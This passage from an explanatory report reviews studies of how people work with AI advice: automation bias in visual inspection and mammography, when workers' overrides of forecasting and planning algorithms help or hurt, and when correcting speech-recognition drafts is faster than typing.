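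The boxes also seem to have had a small effect on how people judged moulds without one. Participants were 0.2 to 0.3 seconds faster at accepting a correct "okay" in the block with boxes, even though these moulds looked identical in both blocks. Knowing that the system could mark a fault may have made an unmarked mould more reassuring. If so, people should also have overlooked more faults when the AI missed them. Errors in those cases did rise, by 3 points in the first experiment and 8 in the second, but with 30 people in each experiment the increases could be due to chance.

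### Large differences between people

In the second experiment, individual error rates on moulds with misplaced highlights covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. People who often declared these moulds fault-free tended to decide quickly.

Search times varied gradually from one person to the next, rather than dividing participants into careful searchers and people who looked only at the box. Only a few nearly stopped searching. Most looked at other parts of the mould before calling it fault-free, but not for long enough. Nobody appears to have followed the AI blindly. Retraining a handful of careless inspectors would therefore probably not solve the same problem in a factory.

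### Why the Siemens workers did better

At Siemens, workers with heatmaps accepted more correct AI verdicts and overrode more wrong ones. In the chocolate study, people with boxes accepted more correct verdicts but did not override more wrong ones. What people saw when the AI missed a fault may partly explain the difference. Siemens workers had a heatmap for every board, including those with high scores, so a faint coloured patch might have drawn their attention to a defect that the score had missed, whereas missed faults in the chocolate had no mark.

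It is harder to interpret why misplaced marks did no visible harm at Siemens, but the most likely explanation is that there were few or none. In the chocolate experiments, 30% of boxes contained no fault, whereas only 3 of the 29 boards that the Siemens AI flagged were false alarms. The AI's score and heatmap also both measured how far a board differed from faultless ones, so they probably agreed on most defects. The workers might still have coped badly with a misplaced heatmap. In earlier experiments that Müller and colleagues review, people relied more on marks that were usually right, and so made more mistakes when one was wrong.

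Experience could also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because novices who did the Siemens task online also gained from heatmaps. Their defect detection rate rose from 66.4% to 77.7%. Evidence from medicine suggests that experience gives some protection against misleading advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with deliberately manipulated AI advice. Heatmaps reduced how often the advice misled junior readers, from 41.7% of cases to 20.0%. Senior readers with heatmaps still went wrong on about one manipulated case in six.

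The simulated AI may have made misplaced marks more harmful than they would be in a factory. Its boxes landed on ordinary chocolate, which a participant could dismiss at a glance. A real heatmap is more likely to land on something that looks odd, such as a speck of dust. An inspector who rejects a defective board because of the dust makes the right decision for the wrong reason, so the error rate doesn't include the mistake. The sharp edge of a box may also matter. Müller and colleagues cite an X-ray experiment in which complete circles around tumours improved detection inside the circles more than broken outlines did, but made people worse at finding tumours outside them.

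An experiment that could decide between these explanations would show factory inspectors and students the same photographs of real products. The researchers would randomly vary how often the heatmap marked the wrong part of a correctly flagged defective product, from never to perhaps one time in five. If both groups missed more defects as misplaced heatmaps became more common, the quality of the highlights would explain most of the contrast. If only the students missed more, their lack of experience would explain most of it. Adding simulated boxes to some of the same products would test whether the artificial marks were to blame.

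An easier first step would be to check the 26 defective boards that the Siemens AI caught. Someone who knows where the defects are could see whether each heatmap marked the right place, and then whether workers approved the boards with misplaced heatmaps more often. There may be too few of these boards to learn much, but we would at least know whether workers ever saw a misplaced heatmap.

### Fewer looks on the Silverline line

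A trial on a working assembly line found a much larger drop in looking, but it's unclear whether that was good or bad. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection cell at the Turkish factory of Silverline, a kitchen appliance maker. A robot arm moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of a cooker hood. Software marks possible defects on a screen and sounds an alert, and an operator accepts or rejects the hood.

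The defect detector was about 85% accurate. Most of its mistakes were false alarms on white hoods, where it classified the control panel's backlit icons as surface damage. The check took 61 seconds per hood, down from 82, with one operator at the station instead of three. Operators reported significantly lower mental demand (P = 0.005), and in eye tracking they looked at the component 82% less often during inspection. Elsewhere, Ünal and colleagues report the 82% as a drop in viewing time, which is a different measure because a person can look less often but for longer.

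The operators may have looked less simply because the robot had taken over the tiring work of scanning every surface, as the researchers designed the cell to do. An operator who looks only at the marked places can give each of them proper attention, and the lower mental demand fits this explanation.

But the operators may also have been checking less. Ünal and colleagues consider 85% accuracy acceptable because an operator verifies every region that the software flags. This catches false alarms, but not defects that the software misses. Catching those now depends on an operator who looks at the product far less than before. The 85% figure doesn't show how many defects the software missed, and the trial has no results for how many of them the operators caught.

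In interviews, several operators said they felt less directly involved in the work and were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI. Their average score for readiness to use new technology was also lower with the cell (2.88) than with manual work (3.18). Despite these doubts, they still looked at the product much less. Workers' caution is therefore a poor safeguard unless it also changes what they check.

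The trial can't isolate the effect of the marks, because the cell also automated functional tests and changed the number of people at the station. To find out whether operators who looked less also missed more, the factory could put hoods with known defects on the line, including some that the software misses, and compare how many defects operators catch with and without the cell. If they caught fewer with it, some of the 21 seconds saved per hood would have come from less thorough inspection.

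### Mammogram readers and the cancers that AI missed

Researchers have run this kind of test on mammograms, where later records show which patients had cancer. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. But in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small study of computer-aided detection on chest X-rays, readers who saw boxes took longer and looked at more of the lungs.

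The danger appears in the cancers that the AI misses. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with prompts from commercial software. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cases with cancer. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

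This effect is much bigger than the one the chocolate experiments found for misses, but the baselines differ. The mammogram readers had no AI in the first round. The chocolate participants saw the wrong verdict of "okay" in both blocks, so their baseline already included any harm from the verdict itself.

False prompts did less harm. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, the median share that readers correctly judged healthy rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three false prompts, where six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI but only two did with it. This resembles the false alarms in the chocolate task, where people checked the marked spot, found nothing and stopped searching.

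Both changes could have another explanation. All the readers did the round without AI first, and if they had become less willing to call a case suspicious by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Comparing the two rounds on just the 26 cancers that the AI detected would help test this. If readers found at least as many of those in the second round, a general reluctance would be a poor explanation.

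The eye-tracking results weakly support the idea that readers searched less. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. A drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why detection almost halved. A more useful measure would be how often they looked at the cancer itself, as in the chocolate experiments. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the researchers found that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. Hall also notes that the study used one company's software and that the readers had little experience of working with AI, so their habits might change with practice.

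Taib and colleagues conclude that the threshold for showing a prompt needs careful adjustment. A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but produce more prompts, which take time to check. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

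## When workers know something the algorithm does not

The Siemens inspectors saw the same boards as the AI, and most of their overrides were needless. A production planner, by contrast, often knows things the software does not. A customer may have phoned to double an order, or a batch of rubber may be stickier than usual. Researchers use the term "private information" for facts that matter to a decision and that the worker has but the algorithm lacks. A worker with private information can be right to override an algorithm that is more accurate on average.

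The field experiments that measure whether such overrides help come from retail, with some results from warehouses. Factory studies mostly describe how planners and operators work, without measuring the effects of their overrides.

### The argument for overriding

For an override to improve the result, four things generally have to be true:

1. The worker has relevant information that the algorithm lacks.
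2. The information is strong enough to change the best decision.
3. The worker changes the suggestion by about the right amount, and leaves it alone when they have nothing to add.
4. The worker wants the same outcome as the employer.

A company can check whether its workers know anything the algorithm does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a statistical test of whether people's forecasts contain information that no algorithm could extract from the data available to it. The paper applies the test to emergency doctors treating gastrointestinal bleeding. People can improve on the algorithm only if they pass the test, but the company still has to turn their knowledge into better decisions.

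A worker's extra knowledge is useful only if it changes the best decision. Suppose software estimates a 10% chance that a pump will fail this week. Replacing the pump costs $1,000 and a failure costs $5,000, so replacement is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 20%. If a technician hears a faint rattle and raises the estimate to 15%, the best decision is still to leave the pump alone. If a loud rattle raises the estimate to 40%, the expected cost of failure is $2,000, so replacing the pump saves $1,000 on average. If one pump in ten rattles loudly, overriding the software in those cases saves an average of $100 per pump across all pumps.

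In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that, in general, the value of consulting a person is the average loss from keeping the software's decision after learning what the person knows. They tested this on chest X-rays with an AI and five radiologists. When correct "healthy" and "diseased" answers counted equally, consulting a radiologist tended to be worth more on the images where the radiologist added more information (an average correlation of 0.48). When a correct "healthy" counted five times as much as a correct "diseased", consulting the radiologist had no estimated value on about 97% of the images where the AI and radiologist disagreed most, although the radiologists knew as much as before.

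People also have to give their knowledge the right weight. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to blend the algorithm's prediction with their own in the same proportion, whether or not they had valuable private information. For example, a person might always average the two predictions. If the algorithm predicts sales of 100 and the person has a worthless hunch of 140, the average of 120 is worse than the algorithm's prediction. If the person knows about a large new order that makes 160 the right figure, the average is 130, which is too low.

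This blending raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which variables the algorithm used cut error by 25%, presumably because they could see what it had left out. In a third, steering people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information cut error by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly recommends asking people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it lacks, instead of asking them for a complete forecast.

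Some overrides have little to do with accuracy. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes research by Sun and colleagues in Alibaba's warehouses. Software recommended a box size for each order without knowing which items fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. But workers also switched to larger boxes, and Sun and colleagues suspect they did this to save effort. A simple count of overrides would not separate the switches based on workers' knowledge of the items from those made to save effort.

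### What data could separate informed overrides from biased ones

A company needs at least three records for each decision: the algorithm's suggestion, the worker's change and the outcome. For forecasts, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, give a test that uses only these. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and η the worker's change. The variance of the final error is

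σε² + ση² + 2cov(ε, η).

The algorithm alone has an error variance of σε², so the changes reduce the variance only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ση².

Workers' changes add variation of their own, so they improve forecasts only if they cancel enough of the algorithm's error to make up for it. Dividing by ση² gives the rule of thumb that raising forecasts by 100 units improves accuracy only if those forecasts were, on average, more than 50 units too low. At the spare-parts chain that Kesavan and colleagues studied, ση² was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so forecasts that merchants raised by 100 units were on average about 87 units too low.

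A result near zero would suggest that workers' changes come from habit or guesswork. A result between 0 and 50 would suggest that workers know something but overreact, in which case the company could shrink their changes instead of forbidding them.

Passing the test doesn't prove that workers have private information, because they may have spotted a pattern in past sales that the algorithm missed. To find out, the company could ask workers to write down their reason before the outcome is known, then check whether the software already had the information behind it.

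Often nobody observes the outcome that would show whether the worker or the algorithm was right. A technician who replaces a pump, for example, never learns whether it would have lasted. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a rational person sees how well the machine did only after choosing to act. That person may never learn the machine's true accuracy and may keep overruling it indefinitely. The cleanest solution is to choose at random which items workers may override and compare the results.

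### Two experiments with car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports the first of two large retail experiments, at a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The merchants did so 71% of the time, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

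The average combines opposite effects, because overrides raised profitability for products in their growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is consistent with merchants knowing things the algorithm does not, since an algorithm has little sales history for a new product and a merchant may know why customers want it.

The 2025 experiment at a spare-parts chain covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. For some products, an inventory algorithm used its own demand forecast, while for others, merchants could change the forecast first. Profitability was 4.92% higher with the merchants' changes than with automation alone.

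The most plausible reason for the reversal is that people intervened at a different point. A merchant may know that demand for a brake pad is about to rise but not be good at balancing storage costs against lost sales. Changing the forecast lets the merchant use that knowledge and leaves the balancing to the algorithm. The experiments may have differed in other ways, though, so this is a guess. New products don't explain the reversal, because only 3% of the products in the second experiment were in their growth stage, and established products with high margins gained too.

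Merchants' knowledge helped most on growth products, where their changes cut the mean squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35 (adjusted for the number of stores). On established products, the error was 2.26 without their changes and 2.25 with them.

The profit from merchants' changes also depended on the product's gross margin. The top tenth of products by margin produced 66% of the net gain, and the top fifth produced 97%. In three of the lower-margin tenths, the changes slightly reduced profit. Yet merchants seem not to have focused much on high-margin products. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. Their changes to the low-margin ones had no detectable effect on profit. A company could probably keep nearly all of the benefit by asking merchants to review only the top fifth.

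Forecast accuracy would have been a poor measure of these profits. Merchants' changes added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, but didn't significantly reduce forecast error for either. Studies that measure only accuracy find modest benefits from human adjustments. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products.

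### Bakers and vending machines

Bakers have information that is hard to put in a database. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and interviewed staff. They found that bakers overruled the forecasts deliberately, using local knowledge and what they could see, smell or feel. The bakers also had aims that had little to do with economic efficiency but were central to their craft.

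This is good evidence that overruling the algorithm can be more than unconscious bias. Whether it improved the results is a separate question that depends on whose aims we use to judge them. For example, if a baker made extra loaves because half-empty shelves seemed wrong, someone measuring waste would count that as an error even though the baker had not misjudged demand.

The vending-machine workers in Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* had a financial incentive to increase sales, but mostly ignored an algorithm's advice on how to do so. Each week, the algorithm chose which drinks to put in each machine in the Tokyo area, then used the sales data to update its estimates. It raised revenue in simulations but not in the field experiment, because workers on average did not follow it, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023).

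Workers said they ignored the algorithm's advice mainly because of the extra work, according to an earlier account from HKUST (2022). High performers were more likely than others to ignore it. Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. This made workers slightly more willing to follow the advice, and high performers were now more likely than others to follow it.

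Workers may have followed the new advice because it included their knowledge, or because they felt some ownership of it. Adherence can also rise without anyone changing their mind, because an algorithm that starts from a worker's own predictions will more often recommend what that worker already wanted to do. Comparing the sales of products on which the two versions of the advice differed would help show whether the workers' predictions improved the advice.

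### Why advice need not save time

Looking for something the algorithm has missed takes time, even when there is nothing to find. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) point out in *Algorithm Reliance* that a worker decides both whether to follow advice and how long to think first. They tested this in a laboratory with roughly 400 people (the figure is from the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*). Participants made recommendations to customers who arrived slowly or quickly. Some participants had a superior algorithm, some had an inferior one and some had none.

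People with the superior algorithm made better recommendations than people without an algorithm, while people with the inferior one made slightly worse recommendations. Working faster would have benefited participants in every condition, but the algorithm sped them up only when it was superior and customers arrived quickly. When customers arrived more slowly, participants apparently spent the time the advice could have saved on deciding whether to follow it.

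Participants in the fast group increasingly defaulted to the algorithm as the experiment went on, and worked especially quickly in the later periods. That is efficient if the algorithm has all the relevant facts. In a factory where planners sometimes know things the algorithm doesn't, the same habit could lead them to stop using that knowledge. The experiment used a customer-service task in a laboratory, so it can't show how often that would happen.

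### What happens in factories

Some of what planners know is out of date. In *The Fifth Column* (DeJans, 2026), an operations researcher describes introducing planning software at one of the world's largest manufacturers, where dozens of planners had coordinated production with spreadsheets. One planner spent 45 minutes adjusting a plan to meet a supplier's minimum order, although the agreement had expired two quarters earlier.

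The software calculated the most profitable plan within limits that planners supplied. At one meeting, planners asked for at least 600 units of a product, no more than 40% of output from any one product programme, and no more than 1,000 units in total. These limits can't all hold, since 600 is more than 40% of 1,000. The spreadsheets had hidden such conflicts, but the software listed the three incompatible limits, and the planners reconsidered the 600-unit minimum.

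The team also let the software break limits that planners wanted to protect. Breaking a limit by an amount s subtracted a penalty p × s from profit, where p reflected how much the limit mattered. This helped reveal that a minimum purchase volume from three years earlier was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle, and the manager responsible removed it that afternoon.

Planners also knew things that the software did not account for. Its first version moved production sharply between products from month to month, which neither the plants nor the suppliers could manage. DeJans's team changed it to look for the steadiest plan among those with nearly the highest profit. The revised software also offered several good plans, so planners could, for example, give up 0.3% of margin to avoid a difficult changeover between products.

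DeJans credits the system with more than 40,000 additional finished units a year and nearly $400 million in profit. This insider's account is valuable for its details of how planners' beliefs turned out to be true or false, which an outsider would struggle to observe, but it is much weaker evidence for the size of the gain. DeJans helped build the system, and outsiders can't check the figures, which are approximate and come from an anonymous company. There was also no comparison group, so changes in demand, prices or suppliers over the two years could account for some of the improvement. And the total combines gains from better calculation with gains from better use of planners' knowledge, so we can't tell how much their overrides contributed.

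A smaller study, *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026), surveyed all 11 planners for the German plants of a multinational manufacturer. The existing software sets the order of jobs a few days ahead, and the planners adjust its plans by hand every day. One possible reason is that they know things the software does not, because the company's databases are incomplete and the software's assumptions are sometimes wrong. But the researchers also describe the software as simplistic, so many of the changes may just repair poor plans. The survey did not measure whether the changes helped.

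Heider and colleagues note that planners can quickly check a firm limit, such as a missing part, but find it much harder to judge a trade-off between preferences. A planner who saw a list of the limits that ruled out a job could therefore spot a missing or incorrect fact.

Software can also lack information about the factory's priorities. In *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025), ten experts gave a scheduling system average ratings above eight out of ten. The system penalised late jobs but not early ones, although finishing early can add storage costs. A planner who knew that the warehouse was full could have run one job up to 1,440 minutes (a full day) later without changing the system's score.

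Machine operators often know things about the material that the algorithm does not. For *Charlie and the Semi-Automated Factory*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) followed eight operators at a tyre factory for six months. In that time, the operators made 57,141 tyres and changed machine settings 44,405 times. Rubber behaves differently as temperature and humidity change, and the factory had no standard way of solving many problems. Some operators adjusted settings before the machine stopped, while others waited until it did.

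The machine gave these operators no AI suggestions, so they had nothing to override. The study does add a source of data, because the machine's logs recorded its condition, the operator's action and the result. If such logs also included AI suggestions, they would have all the records needed to test overrides. Random assignment would still matter, because operators intervene more when a batch is troublesome, which can make good interventions look harmful.

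### Advice for people who follow only some of it

An algorithm can do harm even if every suggestion is right, because people may follow one suggestion and not the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (*Management Science*, January 2026) show this with a two-step decision. The version below adapts their example to a factory and multiplies their numbers by 200.

A planner normally uses a familiar material that earns 100 per batch. The software recommends a new material and then a new machine setting to go with it.

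| Material | Machine setting | Batch earns |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Usual | 100 |
| New | New | 110 |
| New | Usual | −90 |

Suppose the planner follows each suggestion half the time, independently. Half of the batches use the familiar material, a quarter use the new material with the new setting, and a quarter use it with the usual setting. The average is

(0.5 × 100) + (0.25 × 110) + (0.25 × −90) = 55.

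The planner would have earned 100 without the software. The best decision is to switch both material and setting, but the best advice for this planner is to keep the familiar material. Recommending the new material is better only if the planner is more than 95% likely to also switch to the new setting.

Private information can reverse the result. If the planner's usual setting happens to suit the new material so well that the batch earns 310, following half of the suggestions earns an average of 155, which is more than either the planner's normal practice or the software's full plan earns. This can happen only when the software's plan is not already the best possible.

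The basic model treats departures from advice as random, but real planners depart from some suggestions more than others. The paper extends the model to allow for this, though a factory would need to estimate adherence separately for different kinds of suggestion. Sun and colleagues took a simpler approach at Alibaba, changing the recommended box for orders on which workers were more than 50% likely to overrule the software. This reduced overruling by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

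## When correcting a machine transcript is faster than typing one

Annotators who correct a machine draft type less, but they still have to listen to the recording and find the machine's mistakes. The draft saves time only if finding and fixing those mistakes takes less time than typing the words would have.

### Listening, finding and repairing

For one minute of audio, the time to correct a draft is roughly

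C = L + F + n × e × r,

where L is the time spent listening, F is the extra time spent comparing the text with the sound, n is the number of words spoken, e is the draft's word error rate (WER) and r is the average time to repair one error. Let T be the time it takes to listen to the same minute and type it from nothing. Correcting is faster when C is less than T, which means

e < (T − L − F) / (n × r).

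The right-hand side is the break-even error rate.

Suppose a speaker says 150 words in a minute. An annotator needs 60 seconds to listen, another 60 to find the errors and 4 to repair each one, and would need 300 seconds to type the minute from nothing. These are assumed numbers that put the break-even at exactly 30%:

(300 − 60 − 60) / (150 × 4) = 0.30.

| Draft's WER | Listening and finding | Repairing | Total | Compared with typing (300 s) |
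|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 s | 0 s | 120 s | 180 s faster |
| 5% | 120 s | 30 s | 150 s | 150 s faster |
| 10% | 120 s | 60 s | 180 s | 120 s faster |
| 30% | 120 s | 180 s | 300 s | Equal |
| 40% | 120 s | 240 s | 360 s | 60 s slower |

Even a perfect draft takes this annotator two minutes to check, so better software could never save more than 60% of the typing time. The break-even also depends on typing speed. If a faster typist needs 180 seconds for the minute of audio and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even falls to 10%.

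The formula counts each error separately. But an annotator can retype three wrong words in a row at once, and a garbled passage takes longer to understand, so correction time may not rise linearly with the number of errors.

### A measured break-even near 30%

In *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) tested workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to find the error rate at which correcting a machine transcript stops being faster than typing one. Gaur (2015) describes the design of their first study in an earlier paper of the same title. Ten groups of 16 people worked on one-minute clips from TED talks. One group typed from nothing, and the other nine corrected drafts with error rates between 15% and 55%. The researchers produced the worse drafts by restricting the software's search for likely words, so the mistakes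 were ones that real software makes.

Correcting a machine transcript was faster than typing from scratch when the transcript's word error rate (WER) was below about 30%, and slower above that. A second study, in which 16 people each worked with transcripts of varying quality, pointed to the same threshold.

This design is strong because the researchers varied the draft and kept the audio the same. In ordinary work, mumbled speech leads to a worse draft and also slows down the person listening, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the draft.

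The 30% figure is specific to these conditions. TED speakers are rehearsed and rarely interrupted, and the participants were crowd workers, whose typing speed may differ from that of professionals. The workers also only had to get their transcripts' WER below 10%. A stricter standard would add work for both typists and correctors, so it could raise or lower the break-even point.

The time workers took peaked when the draft's word error rate (WER) was about 45%. It fell for worse drafts because more workers deleted them and started over. When the WER was above 50%, 42.5% of workers cleared large parts of the text, compared with 7.1% when it was below 30%.

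### Deleting a draft is also an override

A worker who deletes a draft overrides all of its words, including the correct ones. If the worker then types carefully, a bad decision wastes time but doesn't reduce accuracy, unlike the needless overrides at Siemens.

Annotators therefore decide whether to use the draft at all and, if they do, which words to accept. With a 40% WER, someone who keeps all the right words and fixes all the wrong ones relies on the draft appropriately word by word, but was wrong to use it, because typing from scratch would have been faster. Many of Gaur and colleagues' participants seem to have been in this position when the WER was between 30% and 45%.

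Choosing between correcting a draft and retyping it is difficult because people have to check part of the draft to find out how bad it is. In the worked example, correcting a draft with a 40% word error rate takes 360 seconds. An annotator who gives up after 20 seconds and types the minute of audio from scratch finishes in 320 seconds, but giving up after 60 seconds takes as long as correcting the whole draft.

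In the second study, people who had seen good drafts were less willing to abandon bad ones. Projects that mix clear and noisy recordings could easily create the same habit. To counter this, the software could estimate the quality of each draft and show an empty box when the estimated quality is low.

Judging by the keystroke logs, some workers seem to have drifted into retyping the transcript without deciding to. They typically began by correcting words in place, then added new words without removing the old ones, and deleted the leftover text last.

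### When repairing is no quicker than typing

A test in Portuguese separated the time spent correcting a transcript from the time spent listening. In *What shall we do with an hour of data?*, Tyers and Meyer (2021) trained speech recognition systems for 31 languages in Common Voice, a public collection of voice recordings, and ran two small tests with the Portuguese system.

In the first, Tyers, who speaks Spanish and Catalan and was familiar with Portuguese, transcribed 50 clips from scratch and corrected machine drafts of another 50. He got 59% of characters wrong when typing from scratch. The drafts had 27% of characters wrong, and his corrections reduced that to 17%. The drafts supplied words he could not make out, and he fixed some of their mistakes. The gap is large, though it comes from only one person working on two different sets of clips. The result matters for languages in which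 trained non-native speakers do much of the transcription.

The second test compared the speed of correcting a draft with that of typing from scratch. The correct text was supplied, so there was no need to work out what the speaker had said. Correcting a draft took 288 seconds for 1,932 characters, and typing took 325 seconds for 2,178 characters. Both come to 6.7 characters a second.

A 27% character error rate is much worse than a 27% word error rate, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. On the full Portuguese test set, the system got 26.7% of characters wrong but 73.2% of words. Most words in the drafts contained a mistake, so correcting a draft took about as long as typing the text. Tyers and Meyer present this test as the best case for a native speaker who understands everything at first hearing. That speaker would still have to find the errors by ear, so a draft this bad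 would probably slow them down.

### Time that a better draft cannot save

Most of the editing time at Iceland's parliament was unrelated to recognition errors. Contracted typists normally type a first draft of each speech, which in-house editors prepare for publication. For *Manual Post-Editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018), Fong, Borsky and colleagues instead gave the editors machine drafts of 239 speeches, totalling 11 hours and 33 minutes. Editing these took an average of 3.26 hours per hour of speech, compared with 2.66 hours for typed drafts the following week.

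Fong and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

hours of editing per hour of speech = 2.56 + 0.03 × D,

where D is the difference between the draft and the published text, calculated like WER and given as a percentage. The average D was 24.2%, which adds only about 0.7 hours to the fixed 2.56. The fixed part covers reading through the speech, and also work such as splitting the text into paragraphs and looking up the bills that speakers mentioned.

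Using a second line, for editing time per word, the researchers conclude that machine drafts would match typed ones at a D of 12.6%. The line above gives a break-even of only about 3%, since (2.66 − 2.56) / 0.03 is 3.3. The results differ so much because D predicted editing time poorly, with correlations of 0.33 for time per word and 0.22 for time per hour of speech.

Neither figure contradicts the 30% from Mechanical Turk, because the Icelandic comparison was with editing a person's draft, not with typing from scratch. It also leaves out the typists' hours. If typing an hour of Icelandic speech takes roughly the 3 to 6 hours usual for English, the parliament would have saved several hours of typing and added 0.6 hours of editing.

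The savings were also modest at Gram Vaani, a social enterprise in India whose voice forums let people record messages by phone. Khullar, Burnwal and colleagues (2021), in *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation*, had 13 moderators time their own work with stopwatches over 33 days, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions cut the time for metadata by 6%, for short summaries by 9% and for full transcripts by 18%. (The published seconds for full transcripts, 57 saved out of 339, give 17%.)

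The software filled in only two metadata fields, the speaker's gender and location. Moderators still had to listen to the message, choose a topic, write a title and rate the quality. They wrote most summaries from a one-line template, such as "[who] is calling from [where] about [what]", so a draft transcript helped mainly with names and places.

Drafts could save more typing on full transcripts, but they were often poor. One moderator said that every wrong word meant stopping the recording, replacing the word and restarting playback. The moderators found drafts useful when 10% to 15% of the words were wrong, but often preferred to type when the error rate was higher. That limit is well below the 30% that the formula predicts for people who type quickly or correct errors slowly.

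Savings also depended on the length of the recording:

| Length of recording | Average time for a full transcript | Time saved with a draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 seconds | 135 s | −1 s |
| 20–40 seconds | 192 s | −25 s |
| 40–60 seconds | 316 s | 39 s |
| 60–100 seconds | 476 s | 103 s |
| Over 100 seconds | 608 s | 208 s |

Moderators took longer to transcribe short clips with a draft than without one. A moderator can probably remember a short message and type it in one go, while opening and judging even a short draft takes time. However, the moderators transcribed different recordings with and without drafts, so differences between the recordings may explain some of this pattern.

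Khullar and colleagues also report an overall saving of about 40%, or 54 of the 134 seconds spent on each message. This is hard to accept, since the largest saving in the table is 34% and an overall saving can't exceed the largest individual saving. Their cost estimate is based on 15 messages an hour, or 240 seconds each. At that rate, 54 seconds is a saving of 23%, worth roughly what the speech recognition service cost.

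When the moderators could divide their time freely, they used the drafts to transcribe more messages in full and skip fewer. A manager who looked only at hours worked could have missed this benefit.

### Corrections that the word error rate leaves out

A draft can have a word error rate (WER) of zero and still need a lot of editing. Suppose the software writes "dr patel paid twenty five dollars in may" and the customer wants "Dr. Patel paid $25 in May." Many scoring programs ignore capitals and punctuation and convert numbers to a standard form, so they would count no errors here, though the transcriber has to make six changes.

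Miller, Jetté and Kokotov (2022), in *Human–machine collaboration in transcription*, give this kind of mismatch as a reason a lower WER did not always make transcribers more productive at Rev.com, a transcription company that had moved from typing everything by hand to correcting machine drafts. Their analysis covers a workforce of more than 72,000 people who transcribed over 15,000 hours of audio and video a week, and measures productivity in words per minute and in working time per hour of recording. Miller and colleagues also warn that drafts with too many errors can reduce productivity.

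The Icelandic editors often complained about punctuation, but Fong and colleagues' timings suggest that punctuation errors took less time to fix than wrong words. The editors may still have been right, because the two effects can be separated only in speeches with good words and bad punctuation, or the reverse, and there were only nine of those.

The scoring method can also change the WER. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) added rules for each language's spelling and for compound words, which lowered WER by up to 25 percentage points compared with common scoring software across 52 languages. A difference that large could put the same draft on either side of a 30% threshold.

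### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Speech recognition has improved greatly since these experiments, but much more for some kinds of speech than for others. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a public comparison of 86 systems, with results as of March 2026 for English and five other European languages. It removes punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um" before scoring. Even the best of eight systems had a far higher error rate on the conversations in 22 Indian languages described earlier.

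In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial systems in September 2025. The recordings came from eight people whose dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, was caused by cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease (ALS).

| Speech | WER |
|---|---|
| German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, best system | 2.7% |
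| Short English recordings, best system | 5.4% |
| Long English recordings, best system | 7.3% |
| Conversations in 22 Indian languages, best system | 38.8% |
| Mild dysarthria, range of eight systems | 0.9–7.6% |
| Moderate dysarthria, range of eight systems | 17.7–31.6% |
| Severe dysarthria, range of eight systems | 51.8–68.8% |

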